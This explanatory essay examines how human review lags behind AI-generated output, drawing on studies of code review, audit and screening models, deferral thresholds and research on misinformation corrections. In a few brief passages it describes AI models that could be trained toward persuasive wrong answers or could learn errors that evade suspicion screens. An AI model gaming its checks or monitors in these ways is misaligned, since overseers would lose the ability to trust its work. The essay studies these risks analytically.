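Press reports in October gave the 49% figure, among them Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica article. The figure comes from the August data and measures elapsed time. A pull request that used to take two days from submission to merging now takes about three. Elapsed time includes waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily spend 49% more hours on it.

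The November version reports waiting time and review time separately. Code waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had started. The review time may include time the author spent revising the code. Authors had more revising to do, since the share of pull requests for which reviewers requested changes had nearly doubled in the August data.

Firms seem to have finished only a little more work in return, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The August version rules out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, the tasks that a team marks as done once the code is in use, but the November estimate is 13.7%.

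Chen and Stratton interpret these changes as effects of AI agents. This assumes that firms that adopted early would otherwise have developed in the same way as firms that adopted late. They argue that the timing depends largely on legal approval, security checks and similar steps, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just before a large project, when code and reviews would have increased anyway. Their claim that slow review holds back finished work is harder to show. It relies partly on an economic model, and other things, such as deciding what to build, could also limit output.

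*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between code and finished software in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a developer in real time raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. By these averages, pull requests became about five times as long. Demirer and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with human bottlenecks later in production, but release counts can't show which bottleneck matters most.

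Reviewers under this much pressure could approve more code without reading it. Woodruff wrote that most teams do this, but withdrew the claim after reading the November version. After firms adopted agents, bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and reviewers commented more. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures.

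The rise in comments contrasts with the fall in comments per line that Bodkin and colleagues found in open-source AI projects. This may be because a firm can tell its employees to review more, while an open-source project that relies on volunteers has less control over how they spend their time. In the August data, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

Code reviewers' own accounts are mixed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied developers at a large multinational software company. Three of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft. The team interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. The survey drew 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026.

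The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 56% found it harder to keep up than before, and 22% found it easier. About 60% encountered oversized pull requests more often, and 13% less often. Reviews less thorough than they wanted became more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%.

Reviewers also get less help from authors. About 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described asking why the code worked a certain way and being told that the AI had done it and the author had left it like that. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose of the change alone.

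Respondents were evenly split, however, on whether code now lacked evidence of testing more often, and they said that authors ignored review comments less often than before. The interviewees had complained about ignored comments, perhaps because people with the heaviest review loads see the worst cases. These answers depend on memory and come from one company, where about 9% of those invited responded. They show what reviewers think has changed since AI tools arrived, but can't establish that the tools caused it.

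### Whether AI reviewers lighten the load

If AI can write code faster than people can read it, an obvious response is to have AI review it too. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had already used AI for review. Most thought it had made their reviews better (78%, against 4% who thought it had made them worse) and faster (68%, against 11% who thought it had made them slower).

Yet people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. Newman and colleagues tested four measures, including how often respondents used AI to review code and how often they saw AI-written comments, and found that none was associated with less difficulty.

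This correlation doesn't show that AI review is useless or harmful, because developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it. One interviewee had built a review agent because reviewing the incoming code could have filled eight hours a day. Even if AI review saved such a person two hours, they might still be further behind than a colleague who had few reviews and never used it. To isolate the tool's effect, researchers would have to compare people with similar queues or assign the tool at random.

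Xu and colleagues came closer to doing this with a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for some people and not others. In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on pull requests and leaves the decision to a person. The study covers 3,937 projects written mainly in Python. It followed 689 maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, after Copilot Reviewer first appeared in their reviews, and compared them with 1,902 who had not used it.

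Total work rose after adoption, with maintainers handling about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month, then declined and eventually fell below the comparison group's level. Submissions from automated accounts (bots) kept rising. Human pull requests also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and a third fewer files. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more.

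This part of the study supports a causal reading, though not conclusively. GitHub chose the launch date, but maintainers adopted the tool at different times, partly by choice, and some might have adopted it because their projects were getting busier. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between maintainers and for trends that affected everyone, but it can't fully account for a surge in activity that coincided with adoption. The outcomes are counts of pull requests and comments, so they don't show how many hours of work were added.

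The findings on speed are weaker evidence of cause. Xu and colleagues estimated how likely an open pull request was to be merged at any given moment. Compared with pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, this likelihood was 4.2% higher for human pull requests with a Copilot review and 21.5% lower for bot pull requests with one.

The human and bot pull requests that Copilot reviewed were both compared with all pull requests without a Copilot review, whoever had submitted them. If maintainers are generally slower to merge bot submissions, the result for bots would look much the same even if Copilot had no effect on them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI review speeds up human work and slows down bots. Most of these bots also follow fixed rules, for example to update a software component, and are not AI agents. The 21.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes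 to review AI-written code.

The speed advantage also shrank as pull requests got longer. In a separate estimate that accounted for size, the merging rate for an average-sized pull request was about 16% higher with a Copilot review, and each doubling of the added code reduced this relative advantage by about 2%. This fits the idea that AI comments help less when a reviewer has to understand a large change as a whole, although people may also request Copilot reviews for different kinds of large and small changes.

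People still do most code review. According to the Ars Technica article on Chen and Stratton's data, 80% of firms used some AI code review by March 2026, but AI agents wrote only 23.3% of review comments and took part in reviewing 10.8% of pull requests.

### A backlog in an open-source project

Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying databases. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October.

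One account opened twelve pull requests in less than three hours. Other accounts submitted more than 500 in total across various projects. Lamb concludes that most of the new submissions came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human checking before they reached the project. The project ran automated tests on every submission, and these sometimes took more than seven hours to start.

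Lamb states that a pull request takes much less effort to create than to review, but did not time the reviews, so the ratio of review time to creation time is unknown. One account took at most fifteen minutes, on average, for each of twelve submissions. If each needed an hour of review, the ratio would be at least four. If Lamb could reject each one after two minutes, a reviewer could easily keep pace with that account.

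The rise from 300 to 500 shows only that submissions arrived faster than maintainers merged or closed them. The pattern of submissions makes AI the most likely explanation for much of the rise, but AI's share is uncertain because Lamb judged it from the accounts' behaviour, and a growing project attracts more contributors anyway.

Lamb adds to the larger studies by explaining why the old way of reviewing pull requests stopped working. Writing a pull request used to take enough effort to show that someone cared about the project, and maintainers felt they owed that person a careful review. Once a submission no longer showed effort, maintainers could not carefully review every one. The project now limits contributors without special permissions to three open pull requests each, and Lamb closes submissions more readily when authors don't answer comments.

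Part of a reviewer's work is also to make code possible to check. In one case, the initial code and tests changed more than 1,200 lines. After Lamb asked for revisions, the project merged a version with 191 lines that showed clearly how the program's behaviour would change. Counting merged pull requests would leave out that work.

In January 2026, cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws. According to Xu and colleagues, low-quality AI-written reports had taken up much of the maintainers' attention and led to few useful findings. To dismiss such a report, a maintainer has to establish that the supposed flaw doesn't exist, which can take longer than confirming a real one with a working demonstration.

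### The ratio itself

The measurements in these fields don't support a fixed factor of ten. The *VEX-Bench* average comes closest, but the ratio varied widely with the model that wrote the articles, and Yates's video is a single case. In the four software studies, the only factor of ten comes from a person interviewed by Newman and colleagues, who could produce five pull requests a day but expected "ten times the cost" in feedback, repeated builds and supervision. The interviewee was describing the work of getting their own code accepted and had not measured it.

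In ordinary software work, checking can take well under ten times as long as writing. According to Ars Technica's *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower*, developers in a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR spent 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and changing the AI's code. The developers had requested this code themselves, and the tools dated from early 2025.

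Woodruff reports that, in the November version of their paper, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% after firms adopted agents, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If every hour taken from coding went into review, then 0.227*C* = 0.434*R*, where *C* and *R* are the hours spent on coding and on review before adoption, and *C* is about 1.9 times *R*. On this assumption, a rough estimate for whole firms is that review took about half as much labour as coding before adoption and about as much afterwards.

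These figures cover the work of checking all the code that reviewers read, most of which may have been sound. Refuting a particular error could take much more work relative to making it, but none of the four software studies measured that. The labour figures still help to explain why the balance shifted. Because firms produced 44% more lines of code, review labour per line hardly changed, while coding labour per line fell by almost half.

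If writing takes less and less work while checking takes as much as it does now, the ratio of checking to writing will keep rising and eventually pass ten. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does.

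## How many errors get through when only part of the work is checked

When output grows faster than review, some work goes into use unchecked. The number of errors that get through depends on how much work there is, how often it is wrong, how much of it reviewers can check, and how often a check catches an error.

Let *N* be the number of outputs, *e* the share of them that are wrong, *B* the hours available for review, *c* the hours one check takes, and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. Reviewers have time for *B*/*c* checks, so they check a share *s* = min(1, *B*/(*Nc*)) of the outputs. If they choose outputs at random, they catch *N* × *e* × *s* × *d* errors on average, and if the organisation accepts all the unchecked work, the remaining *N* × *e* × (1 − *s* × *d*) get through.

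Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 outputs a month, of which 2% are wrong. Reviewers have 100 hours, each check takes 30 minutes, and checking a wrong output reveals the error 70% of the time. The reviewers can check 200 outputs, which contain four of the 20 errors on average. They catch 2.8 of those four, so 17.2 of the 20 get through. The table shows how these results change if the agents then produce three times as much work with half the error rate, and if a check takes only six minutes.

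| Situation | Errors made | Outputs checked | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 outputs, 2% wrong, 30-minute checks | 20 | 200 | 2.8 | 17.2 |
| 3,000 outputs, 1% wrong, 30-minute checks | 30 | 200 | 1.4 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 outputs, 2% wrong, 6-minute checks | 20 | 1,000 | 14 | 6 |
| 3,000 outputs, 1% wrong, 6-minute checks | 30 | 1,000 | 7 | 23 |

With 30-minute checks, 66% more errors get through when the agents are more accurate. The agents make 50% more errors in total because they produce more outputs, and reviewers catch half as many because they still check 200 outputs, each of which is less likely to be wrong. But escaped errors fall from 1.7% to just under 1% of all outputs. This is an improvement if the extra outputs replace work that people did less accurately, but it makes things worse if the extra work wasn't needed and each escaped error can do serious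 harm.

### Which variable matters when

When there are more outputs than reviewers can check, the number of escaped errors simplifies to *e* × (*N* − *dB*/*c*). The number of errors reviewers catch doesn't depend on *N*, so at a 2% error rate, every additional 100 outputs add two escaped errors.

In the first row of the table, doubling the review hours would raise the number of errors caught from 2.8 to 5.6 and leave 14.4 undetected. Making every check perfect would leave 16, and halving the error rate would leave 8.6. When reviewers check only a fifth of the work, a more accurate model therefore helps much more than more careful reviewers, if the volume of work stays the same.

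Once reviewers check everything, extra hours help only if they improve the checks. In the third row, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% would reduce escaped errors from six to two.

A six-minute check will probably catch fewer errors than a 30-minute one. But while time is short, the total caught depends on the number caught per hour, which is proportional to *d*/*c*. If the 30-minute check catches 70% of errors, six-minute checks catch more overall when their detection rate is above 14%, a fifth of 70%. This favours quick checks as long as all errors matter equally. Six minutes might be enough to find an invented reference in the council's report, but probably not the misleading comparison in its lead analysis.

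The detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer, since people tend to miss rare things. That would make the second and fourth rows too optimistic.

### A shrinking share of verifiable work

The formula takes the cost of a check as given. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how that cost could change as AI improves. In its model, firms automate a task when using an AI agent costs less than a person's wage. They have people check the result if a check costs less than the most they will pay for one. More computing power lowers the cost of automating. The cost of a check is the checker's wage multiplied by the feedback time and divided by the checker's experience. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good, which is milliseconds for code that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment.

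The verifiable share, *s*ᵥ, is the fraction of automated work that people have the resources to check. The harm from the unchecked work is (1 − τ) × (1 − *s*ᵥ) × *L*ₐ, where *L*ₐ is the amount of AI labour and τ measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want. This is the escaped-error formula when checks catch every error and the error rate is 1 − τ.

Catalini and colleagues expect the verifiable share to shrink for two reasons. AI agents take on longer tasks whose results are harder to check, and people lose the experience they need to check them, because AI now does the routine work that juniors used to learn from. In the simplest version of the model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. If routine work falls from half of people's time to a fifth and no practice replaces it, experience falls by 60% and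 a check costs 2.5 times as much. A check that cost £400 would then cost £1,000, and a firm willing to pay at most £800 would stop making it.

The first reason depends on the order in which AI takes over tasks. If newly automated tasks are easier to check than earlier ones, the verifiable share of automated work rises. According to the paper, early AI products did well where people could verify the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. This makes it plausible that harder-to-check tasks will be automated later, which would lower the verifiable share, but the model includes no data on the order.

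The conclusion depends above all on human checking capacity staying limited. Capacity can grow in the short run, as Chen and Stratton found at firms that adopted coding agents. But by the rough calculation above, these firms had spent about 1.9 hours on coding for every hour of review, so even moving all of their coders to review would give them only 2.9 times as many review hours as before.

AI could eventually do the checking. In Catalini and colleagues' equations, this makes checks cheaper as computing power grows, but they reject it as a solution because an AI checker may share blind spots with the AI it checks. They represent this problem with a penalty that they assume is large but don't estimate. If the penalty were small, most of their argument for a limit on checking would fail.

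The bound also depends partly on how the model defines verification. Once software can perform a check, as with a unit test, that check counts as ordinary production in the model, so "verification" covers only the checks people still have to do. Those checks can remain slow and expensive even as they become a smaller share of the checking users need.

Firms also choose how much to spend on checks. In the model, they spend more when they pay for a larger share of the harm, and almost nothing when others bear it. Catalini and colleagues therefore don't regard the decline as inevitable. They recommend stricter liability, simulated practice for future experts, and tools that reveal failures sooner.

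### When the load outgrows the reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that careful review is possible only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time each one takes to review properly, and *C* is the total time reviewers have. The argument applies to fields such as patent examination, court filings and peer review, where errors can do severe harm, no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is correct, a person is accountable for mistakes, and anyone can submit.

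If the load *V* × *L* grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually exceeds capacity. Suppose reviewers start with twice the capacity they need and the load grows by 30% a year. Without hiring, they keep up for 2.6 years. If the staff grows each year by a tenth of its original size, they keep up for about 3.9 years. Doubling the staff at the start, with no later hiring, adds 2.6 years to the original 2.6, whatever the staff's original size.

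Naito concludes that institutions should slow the growth of the load, but this isn't always better than hiring. In this example, reducing growth from 30% to 15% adds only 2.3 years, slightly less than doubling the staff would. A lasting solution requires the load to stop growing, or capacity to grow at the same percentage rate as the load.

Compound growth is the weakest premise in Naito's argument. Naito cites a study in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89%, but these were one-time increases. If submissions rose by 89% and then levelled off, doubling the number of reviewers would be enough to keep up. Naito says the capacity constraint is an uncalibrated hypothesis, and that the argument would no longer be persuasive if software could verify a growing share of the work.

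The evidence is better on what happens when reviewers are short of time. Naito describes a study of US patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. In the formula, overloaded reviewers may keep *s* at 100% by letting *d* fall, so every item still appears to have been reviewed.

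Naito proposes limiting what enters review without judging its content. Each verified person could make a limited number of submissions, and reviewers would work a fixed number of hours. A score based on countable features, such as pages and patent claims, would identify unusually heavy submissions. To submit more or heavier work, people would have to spend hours waiting at an office. Naito offers the waiting only as proof that a suitable mechanism exists, and hopes for a better one.

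In simulations with assumed parameters, the load first exceeds capacity in year 8 in the median case, compared with year 5 if the institution only adds reviewers. This advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years.

A cap on review hours protects the quality of each review, but it can't guarantee a prompt decision. By year 10, half of the demand exceeds capacity in the median run, compared with 82% when adding reviewers is the only change. The institution then has to ration reviews by making people wait, setting quotas or holding lotteries.

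### Random audits with a penalty

If producers can choose whether to cut corners, random audits can prevent errors in work that nobody inspects. Suppose cheating gains a producer *G*, an audit happens with probability *a* and detects cheating with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*. On average, cheating yields *G* − *adF*, so the producer loses by cheating if *a* > *G*/(*dF*).

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies this reasoning to welfare claims. For example, if a person entitled to £300 claims £500 and the penalty is £1,000, the agency has to audit more than 20% of the £500 claims to make lying unprofitable. If an audit detects only 70% of false claims, that threshold rises to about 29%. In the paper's model, people lie if their honest payment is worth less than the most profitable lie, and tell the truth if it is worth more. A small cut in audits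 can therefore make a whole group switch to cheating at once.

Audits can also take a long time to find a particular fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and has an 80% chance of detecting a deficiency in a control that is inspected. A given deficiency has a 32% chance of detection in one year and a 69% chance over three. The paper recommends raising the detection rate instead of hiring more auditors. But in its formula, inspecting ten controls raises the chance of detection as much as making the eight inspections perfect, so the better choice depends on which is cheaper.

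In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a penalty for an AI model is a training signal that makes a behaviour less likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. The model receives a reward of *r*₁ for a sound answer or an unaudited one, and *r*₂ when an audit finds a fault. Ordinary training may also favour persuasive wrong answers, which the paper represents as an extra reward Ω. If *a* is the share of answers audited, a faulty answer receives (1 − *a*)*r*₁ + *ar*₂ + Ω on average and a sound one receives *r*₁, so training favours sound answers if *a*(*r*₁ − *r*₂) > Ω. If *r*₁ is 1, *r*₂ is −1 and Ω is 0.2, the audit rate has to be above 10%. Lowering *r*₂ to −3 reduces that threshold to 5%.

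Penalizing errors found in audits changes a model's behavior only if the audit results feed into training, though auditing a finished model might still deter the company that runs it. A penalty also cannot prevent mistakes the model has no way to avoid, except by teaching it not to answer.

Harsher penalties can also reduce auditing if the auditor responds to incentives. When most answers are sound, audits rarely find anything, so the auditor has less reason to carry them out. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues analyse, the share of sound answers at equilibrium depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs, so a harsher penalty reduces auditing without improving the answers. Das and colleagues find that harsher penalties can only help, because in their model the agency commits to an audit rate in advance. An organisation that relies on audits should therefore set the rate in advance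 and keep to it even when audits find nothing.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one small language model wrote code or declined to, and another wrote tests intended to expose bugs. The researchers adjusted the rewards during training to try to keep both models honest. With adjusted rewards, the share of tasks on which the first model submitted wrong code fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, it stayed near 60%. On a separate benchmark, the share was 57% with adjusted rewards and 84% with a simple fixed reward.

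On that benchmark, the model declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the one with the fixed reward. The experiment used only one training run per method. It also doesn't show that partial checking is enough, because the researchers ran reference tests on every program to assign the rewards.

### Cheap screening before deep checks

Reviewers can catch more errors than they would with random selection if a quick screening method, such as scoring by an AI model, indicates which outputs are likely to be wrong. The number of errors that get through is then *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *d*), where *r* is the share of all errors that are in the checked outputs. With random selection, *r* equals *s*. If screening puts 60% of the errors into the 200 outputs that reviewers check, they catch 8.4 of the 20 errors and 11.6 get through. Without screening, reviewers would need three times as many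 hours to catch that many.

*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) derives a limit on the gain from screening. Suppose a quick screen covers *K* items, of which a share *p* are worth a deep check, and reviewers can make *M* deep checks. The share of deep checks that find something is at most about *p* + 0.59√(*JK*/*M*), where *J* is the information, in bits, that the screening score gives about whether an item is worth checking. Because of the square root, screening four times as many items can at most double the second term. When reviewers can check only a tiny fraction of the items, even that increase requires a few items to stand out strongly from the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain grows only logarithmically.

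You's analysis counts what reviewers find, which suits someone looking for a few useful items in a large pile. Someone responsible for the whole pile gains less from a larger *K*, because more items also bring more errors to miss. The analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. A model whose training rewards a low suspicion score could learn to make errors that the screen misses.

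Choosing carefully which cases experts review can save a lot of their time. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model sorted patients' treatments into successive lines of therapy, and physicians reviewed some of the results. The software sent them the cases where earlier physician decisions on similar patients gave the model's answer the least support. In a simulation, this reduced the remaining error to 5% with 46% less review than random selection and 28% less than selection by the model's stated confidence.

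The outputs most likely to be wrong aren't always the ones most worth checking. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking outputs by their risk of error and also by how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it, and how much effort the review would take. When reviewers could check 20% of the outputs, this ranking left users exposed to about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone. It did better on a second measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers can act on.

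When reviewers check only outputs with high suspicion scores, errors with low scores go into use, and the reviewers never learn how many there are. To find out, they need to check some outputs at random, though a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 200 random checks find three errors, checking every output could plausibly find errors in anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3% of them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests combining a carefully designed sample of human ratings with AI ratings of every output, which can make the estimate more precise when the two sets of ratings are closely related. It cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

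### Rejecting whatever nobody has checked

An organisation can also refuse to use unchecked work. The only errors that get through are then the ones reviewers miss, and their number is *N* × *s* × *e* × (1 − *d*). In the original example, that is 1.2 errors instead of 17.2. If the volume triples and the error rate halves, the number falls to 0.6, because reviewers still approve at most 200 outputs.

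Default rejection discards 800 outputs, of which 784 are sound. The organisation loses 49 sound outputs for each error it avoids, so default rejection makes sense only if an error does more than 49 times as much harm as a sound output does good. This ratio rises as AI models become more accurate. At a 1% error rate, the organisation loses 99 sound outputs per error avoided.

If every output is held until someone reviews it, none goes out unchecked, but the delays grow. If 1,000 outputs arrive every month and reviewers clear 200, the queue grows by 800 a month, and an output that arrives at the end of the first year will wait four years for review.

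A less drastic approach is to become more cautious after something goes wrong. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) give an AI agent a cautious default action, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score each action the agent proposes, and the agent loses points according to how far those scores differ from the scores for the default. λ sets the weight of this deduction. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the step size. If α is 2%, 49 harmless actions undo the extra caution from one harmful action.

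Over time, the rate of harm settles at or below the target, α, even if the agent's situations are chosen to be difficult. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the measured rates came close to the targets. The guarantee requires the default to be safe, and doing nothing isn't safe when the task is to fix a security flaw. It also requires someone to find out whether each action did harm. If people notice only 70% of the harm, the true rate can be almost 3% under a target of 2%. Overman and Bayati note that too much caution paralyses the agent.

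### Deferring uncertain cases to a person

An AI system can act when it is confident and ask a person when it isn't. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the best threshold. If the system is right with probability *q*, an error costs *L* and a review costs *c*, acting without review costs (1 − *q*) × *L* on average. The system should therefore ask whenever *q* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If a review costs £20 and an error £1,000, it should act only when it is at least 98% likely to be right.

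The rule works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning it is right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence. If it is right only 90% of the time, each of those answers costs £100 on average, while a review costs £20. The reviewer can also be wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore evaluates the reliability of the AI system and its human reviewers together. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, a review is worth less and the threshold in the example falls to about 97%.

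Even a well-calibrated system can leave most cases for people to decide. In one set of tests in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a calibrated system could decide 42% of cases when its decisions had to be 95% accurate and 57.5% when they had to be 90% accurate. With a language model's own probability estimates instead, the share at 95% accuracy was close to zero.

If 1,000 such cases arrived each month, the calibrated system would decide 420 at the stricter standard, with up to 21 errors, and refer the other 580 to people, who would need 290 hours at 30 minutes per case. The threshold formula includes the price of a review but not the number of reviewers. A team with 100 hours a month could review only 200 cases, and would have to either let the other 380 wait or lower the threshold and accept more errors.

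## What a correction does to a false belief, and for how long

When an error escapes review, people may believe it before anyone finds it. A correction usually weakens the belief without removing it. The continued influence effect is the finding that people keep reasoning from information they know has been retracted. A councillor who has learned that the figure for lead in the drinking-water report came from an invented article might still bring up lead poisoning when a resident asks why the budget rose.

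### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert published the standard experiment on this effect in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, describe its design and repeated part of it online. Participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire. The sixth implies that someone had carelessly left oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, which would explain the fire. In the thirteenth, some participants read that the closet held no such materials, while others read that the injured firefighters have left hospital. One of the corrected groups also reads, in the fourteenth message, that the fire was arson.

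Participants then answer questions such as why the fire spread so quickly or what might have caused the fumes, and the researchers count the answers that blame the paint or the cylinders. The online version had six of these questions, so scores ran from 0 to 6. An answer about exploding gas cylinders earned a point, but a general mention of flammable things did not. Other questions tested whether people remembered the story and the correction. The questions about causes are indirect because someone can know that the closet held no cylinders and still use them to explain the fumes.

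It is useful to compare the corrected group with two control groups. The first reads about the paint and cylinders but gets no correction. This comparison gives the correction effect, which is how much a correction lowers belief in a false claim. The second never reads about the paint and cylinders. This comparison gives the persistence effect, which is how much more people believe a false claim after a correction than if they had never read it.

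Suppose people average 3 points without a correction and 1.5 with one. People who never read about the paint average 0.5, since a few will guess something similar. The false message then added 2.5 points, and the correction removed 1.5 of them, or 60%. Those 1.5 points are the correction effect, and the remaining 1 point is the persistence effect.

In most such experiments, corrected readers mention the false cause more often than people who never read about it. They usually mention it less often than uncorrected readers, but in some experiments the correction makes no detectable difference. The false cause still influences people who demonstrably remember the correction, and people who were warned beforehand that misinformation tends to persist.

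In the online version, with 78 participants, the correction clearly reduced mentions of the paint and cylinders. Every group had read about them, so the experiment measured the correction effect but not the persistence effect. Naming arson as the real cause made no clear further difference, but the experiment could easily have missed one because the two corrected groups had only 21 and 25 people.

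### Two explanations

Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, describe the two leading accounts of continued influence. According to the mental-model account, people want a complete story of what happened and why. One news report in their experiments says a football club has left its star player out of an important match because of a failed drug test. The club's chairman later denies this but gives no other reason. A reader who accepts the denial no longer has an explanation for the player's absence, and may fall back on the drug test because it provides one.

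According to the selective-retrieval account, people keep both the false claim and the correction in memory but may recall only the claim. A familiar claim comes to mind quickly and automatically. Remembering that it was false, and who said so, takes a slower and more deliberate search. If that search fails, the person uses the false claim.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour either account. Forgetting seems to matter, because corrected beliefs drift back further after longer delays and in older adults, according to *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*. Continued influence in people who remember the correction is weaker evidence for the mental-model account than it seems, because a question about the correction reminds people of it more strongly than a question about the fumes does. Someone could pass the memory test without having thought of the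 correction when they answered the question about the fumes a minute earlier.

The accounts suggest different remedies. Reminders should help if people forget corrections, but if the problem is that a correction leaves them without a cause, it should supply another one. In the case of the report's lead pipe analysis, it would be better to tell councillors that lead levels fell almost as much in districts that kept their old pipes, and why, than to tell them only that the 30% figure is unsound.

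People may also believe a falsehood more firmly if they have thought about it. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, suggests that people who work out how a false claim could be true form a mental model that is harder to change. If so, the councillor who put the lead figure into a speech would be harder to correct than one who skimmed the report.

### How large the effects are

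Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, usually express these effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Presenting false information had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08, the correction effect was 1.14 to 1.33, and the persistence effect was 0.75 to 1.06. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a correction effect of 1.14 means that about 87% of uncorrected people believed the falsehood more strongly than the average corrected person did. Corrections worked less well when people had thought of reasons to support the falsehood, as the mental-model account predicts.

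These are large effects in both directions. But in 2023 two of the same researchers, Chan and Albarracin, published a meta-analysis of attempts to debunk misinformation relevant to science, such as false claims about vaccines and climate change, and concluded that the attempts were, on average, not successful. They originally estimated the effect at *d* = 0.19, then lowered it to 0.11 after correcting mistakes in their coding. The corrected estimate is based on 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26.

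Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that Chan and Albarracin had calculated this average by pooling correction effects, counted as positive, with persistence effects, counted as negative. This is like taking a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, and concluding that the diet had no effect.

Let *M* be the amount by which false information raises belief, and *k* the share of that increase that a correction removes. The correction effect is then *kM* and the persistence effect is (1 − *k*)*M*. If the pooled average includes equal numbers of each effect, it is (*kM* − (1 − *k*)*M*)/2, or (2*k* − 1)*M*/2. This average is zero when the correction removes exactly half of the added belief, whatever the size of *M*, and negative when the correction removes less than half, such as 40%.

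Simmons analysed the two kinds of effect separately and found a correction effect of 0.48 and a persistence effect of 0.39. The pooled estimate was slightly positive mainly because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis.

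Chan and Albarracin defended the pooling in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). They use "debunking" to mean overcoming a misconception, so a score of zero means that as much false belief remained as the correction removed. Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. Pooling let them use the other 72% as well, which suited their main purpose of finding out what makes corrections work better or worse.

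They also found signs of publication bias. Studies with weak correction effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and so did studies in which little false belief persisted. This gives reason to suspect that both effects are smaller than published results suggest. The pooled data looked more balanced, but biases in opposite directions would partly cancel when pooled, so this doesn't show that the average is meaningful.

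The reply gives the correction effect on its own as 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons's figure is higher because it comes from a different statistical model. An effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of uncorrected people believe the falsehood more strongly than the average corrected person does. If corrections had no effect, that share would be 50%. So corrections of science misinformation work, but not very strongly.

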